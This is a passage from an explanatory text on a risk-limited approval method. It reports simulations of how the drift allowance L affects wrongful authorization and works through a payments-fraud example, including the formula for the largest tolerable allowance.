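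Setting the allowance L too low can cause the method to authorize unsafe regions. Deng simulated regions whose true risk was slightly above the limit. With the correct allowance, the method wrongly authorized them at most 4.1% of the time. With half the correct allowance, this rose to as much as 61%, and with none, to nearly 100%. Setting L 50% too high almost eliminated these mistakes, but it also reduced the chance of authorizing a safe region from 29.5% to 1.2%.

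An operator can also work backwards and calculate the largest allowance that a region can tolerate:

largest L = (error limit − U) / average age of the labels

In the online payments example, the labels were 15.2 days old on average, so this is (2 − 1.906)/15.2, or about 0.006 percentage points a day. Automatic approval was justified only if the risk had risen by no more than 0.09 points since the audits. Fraud analysts could discuss whether that was plausible, but even afterwards the labels could not show whether it was true. Of the 2,777 approved payments, 41 (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent. That is within the limit and 0.2 points above the rate in the audits, a difference small enough to be due to chance.
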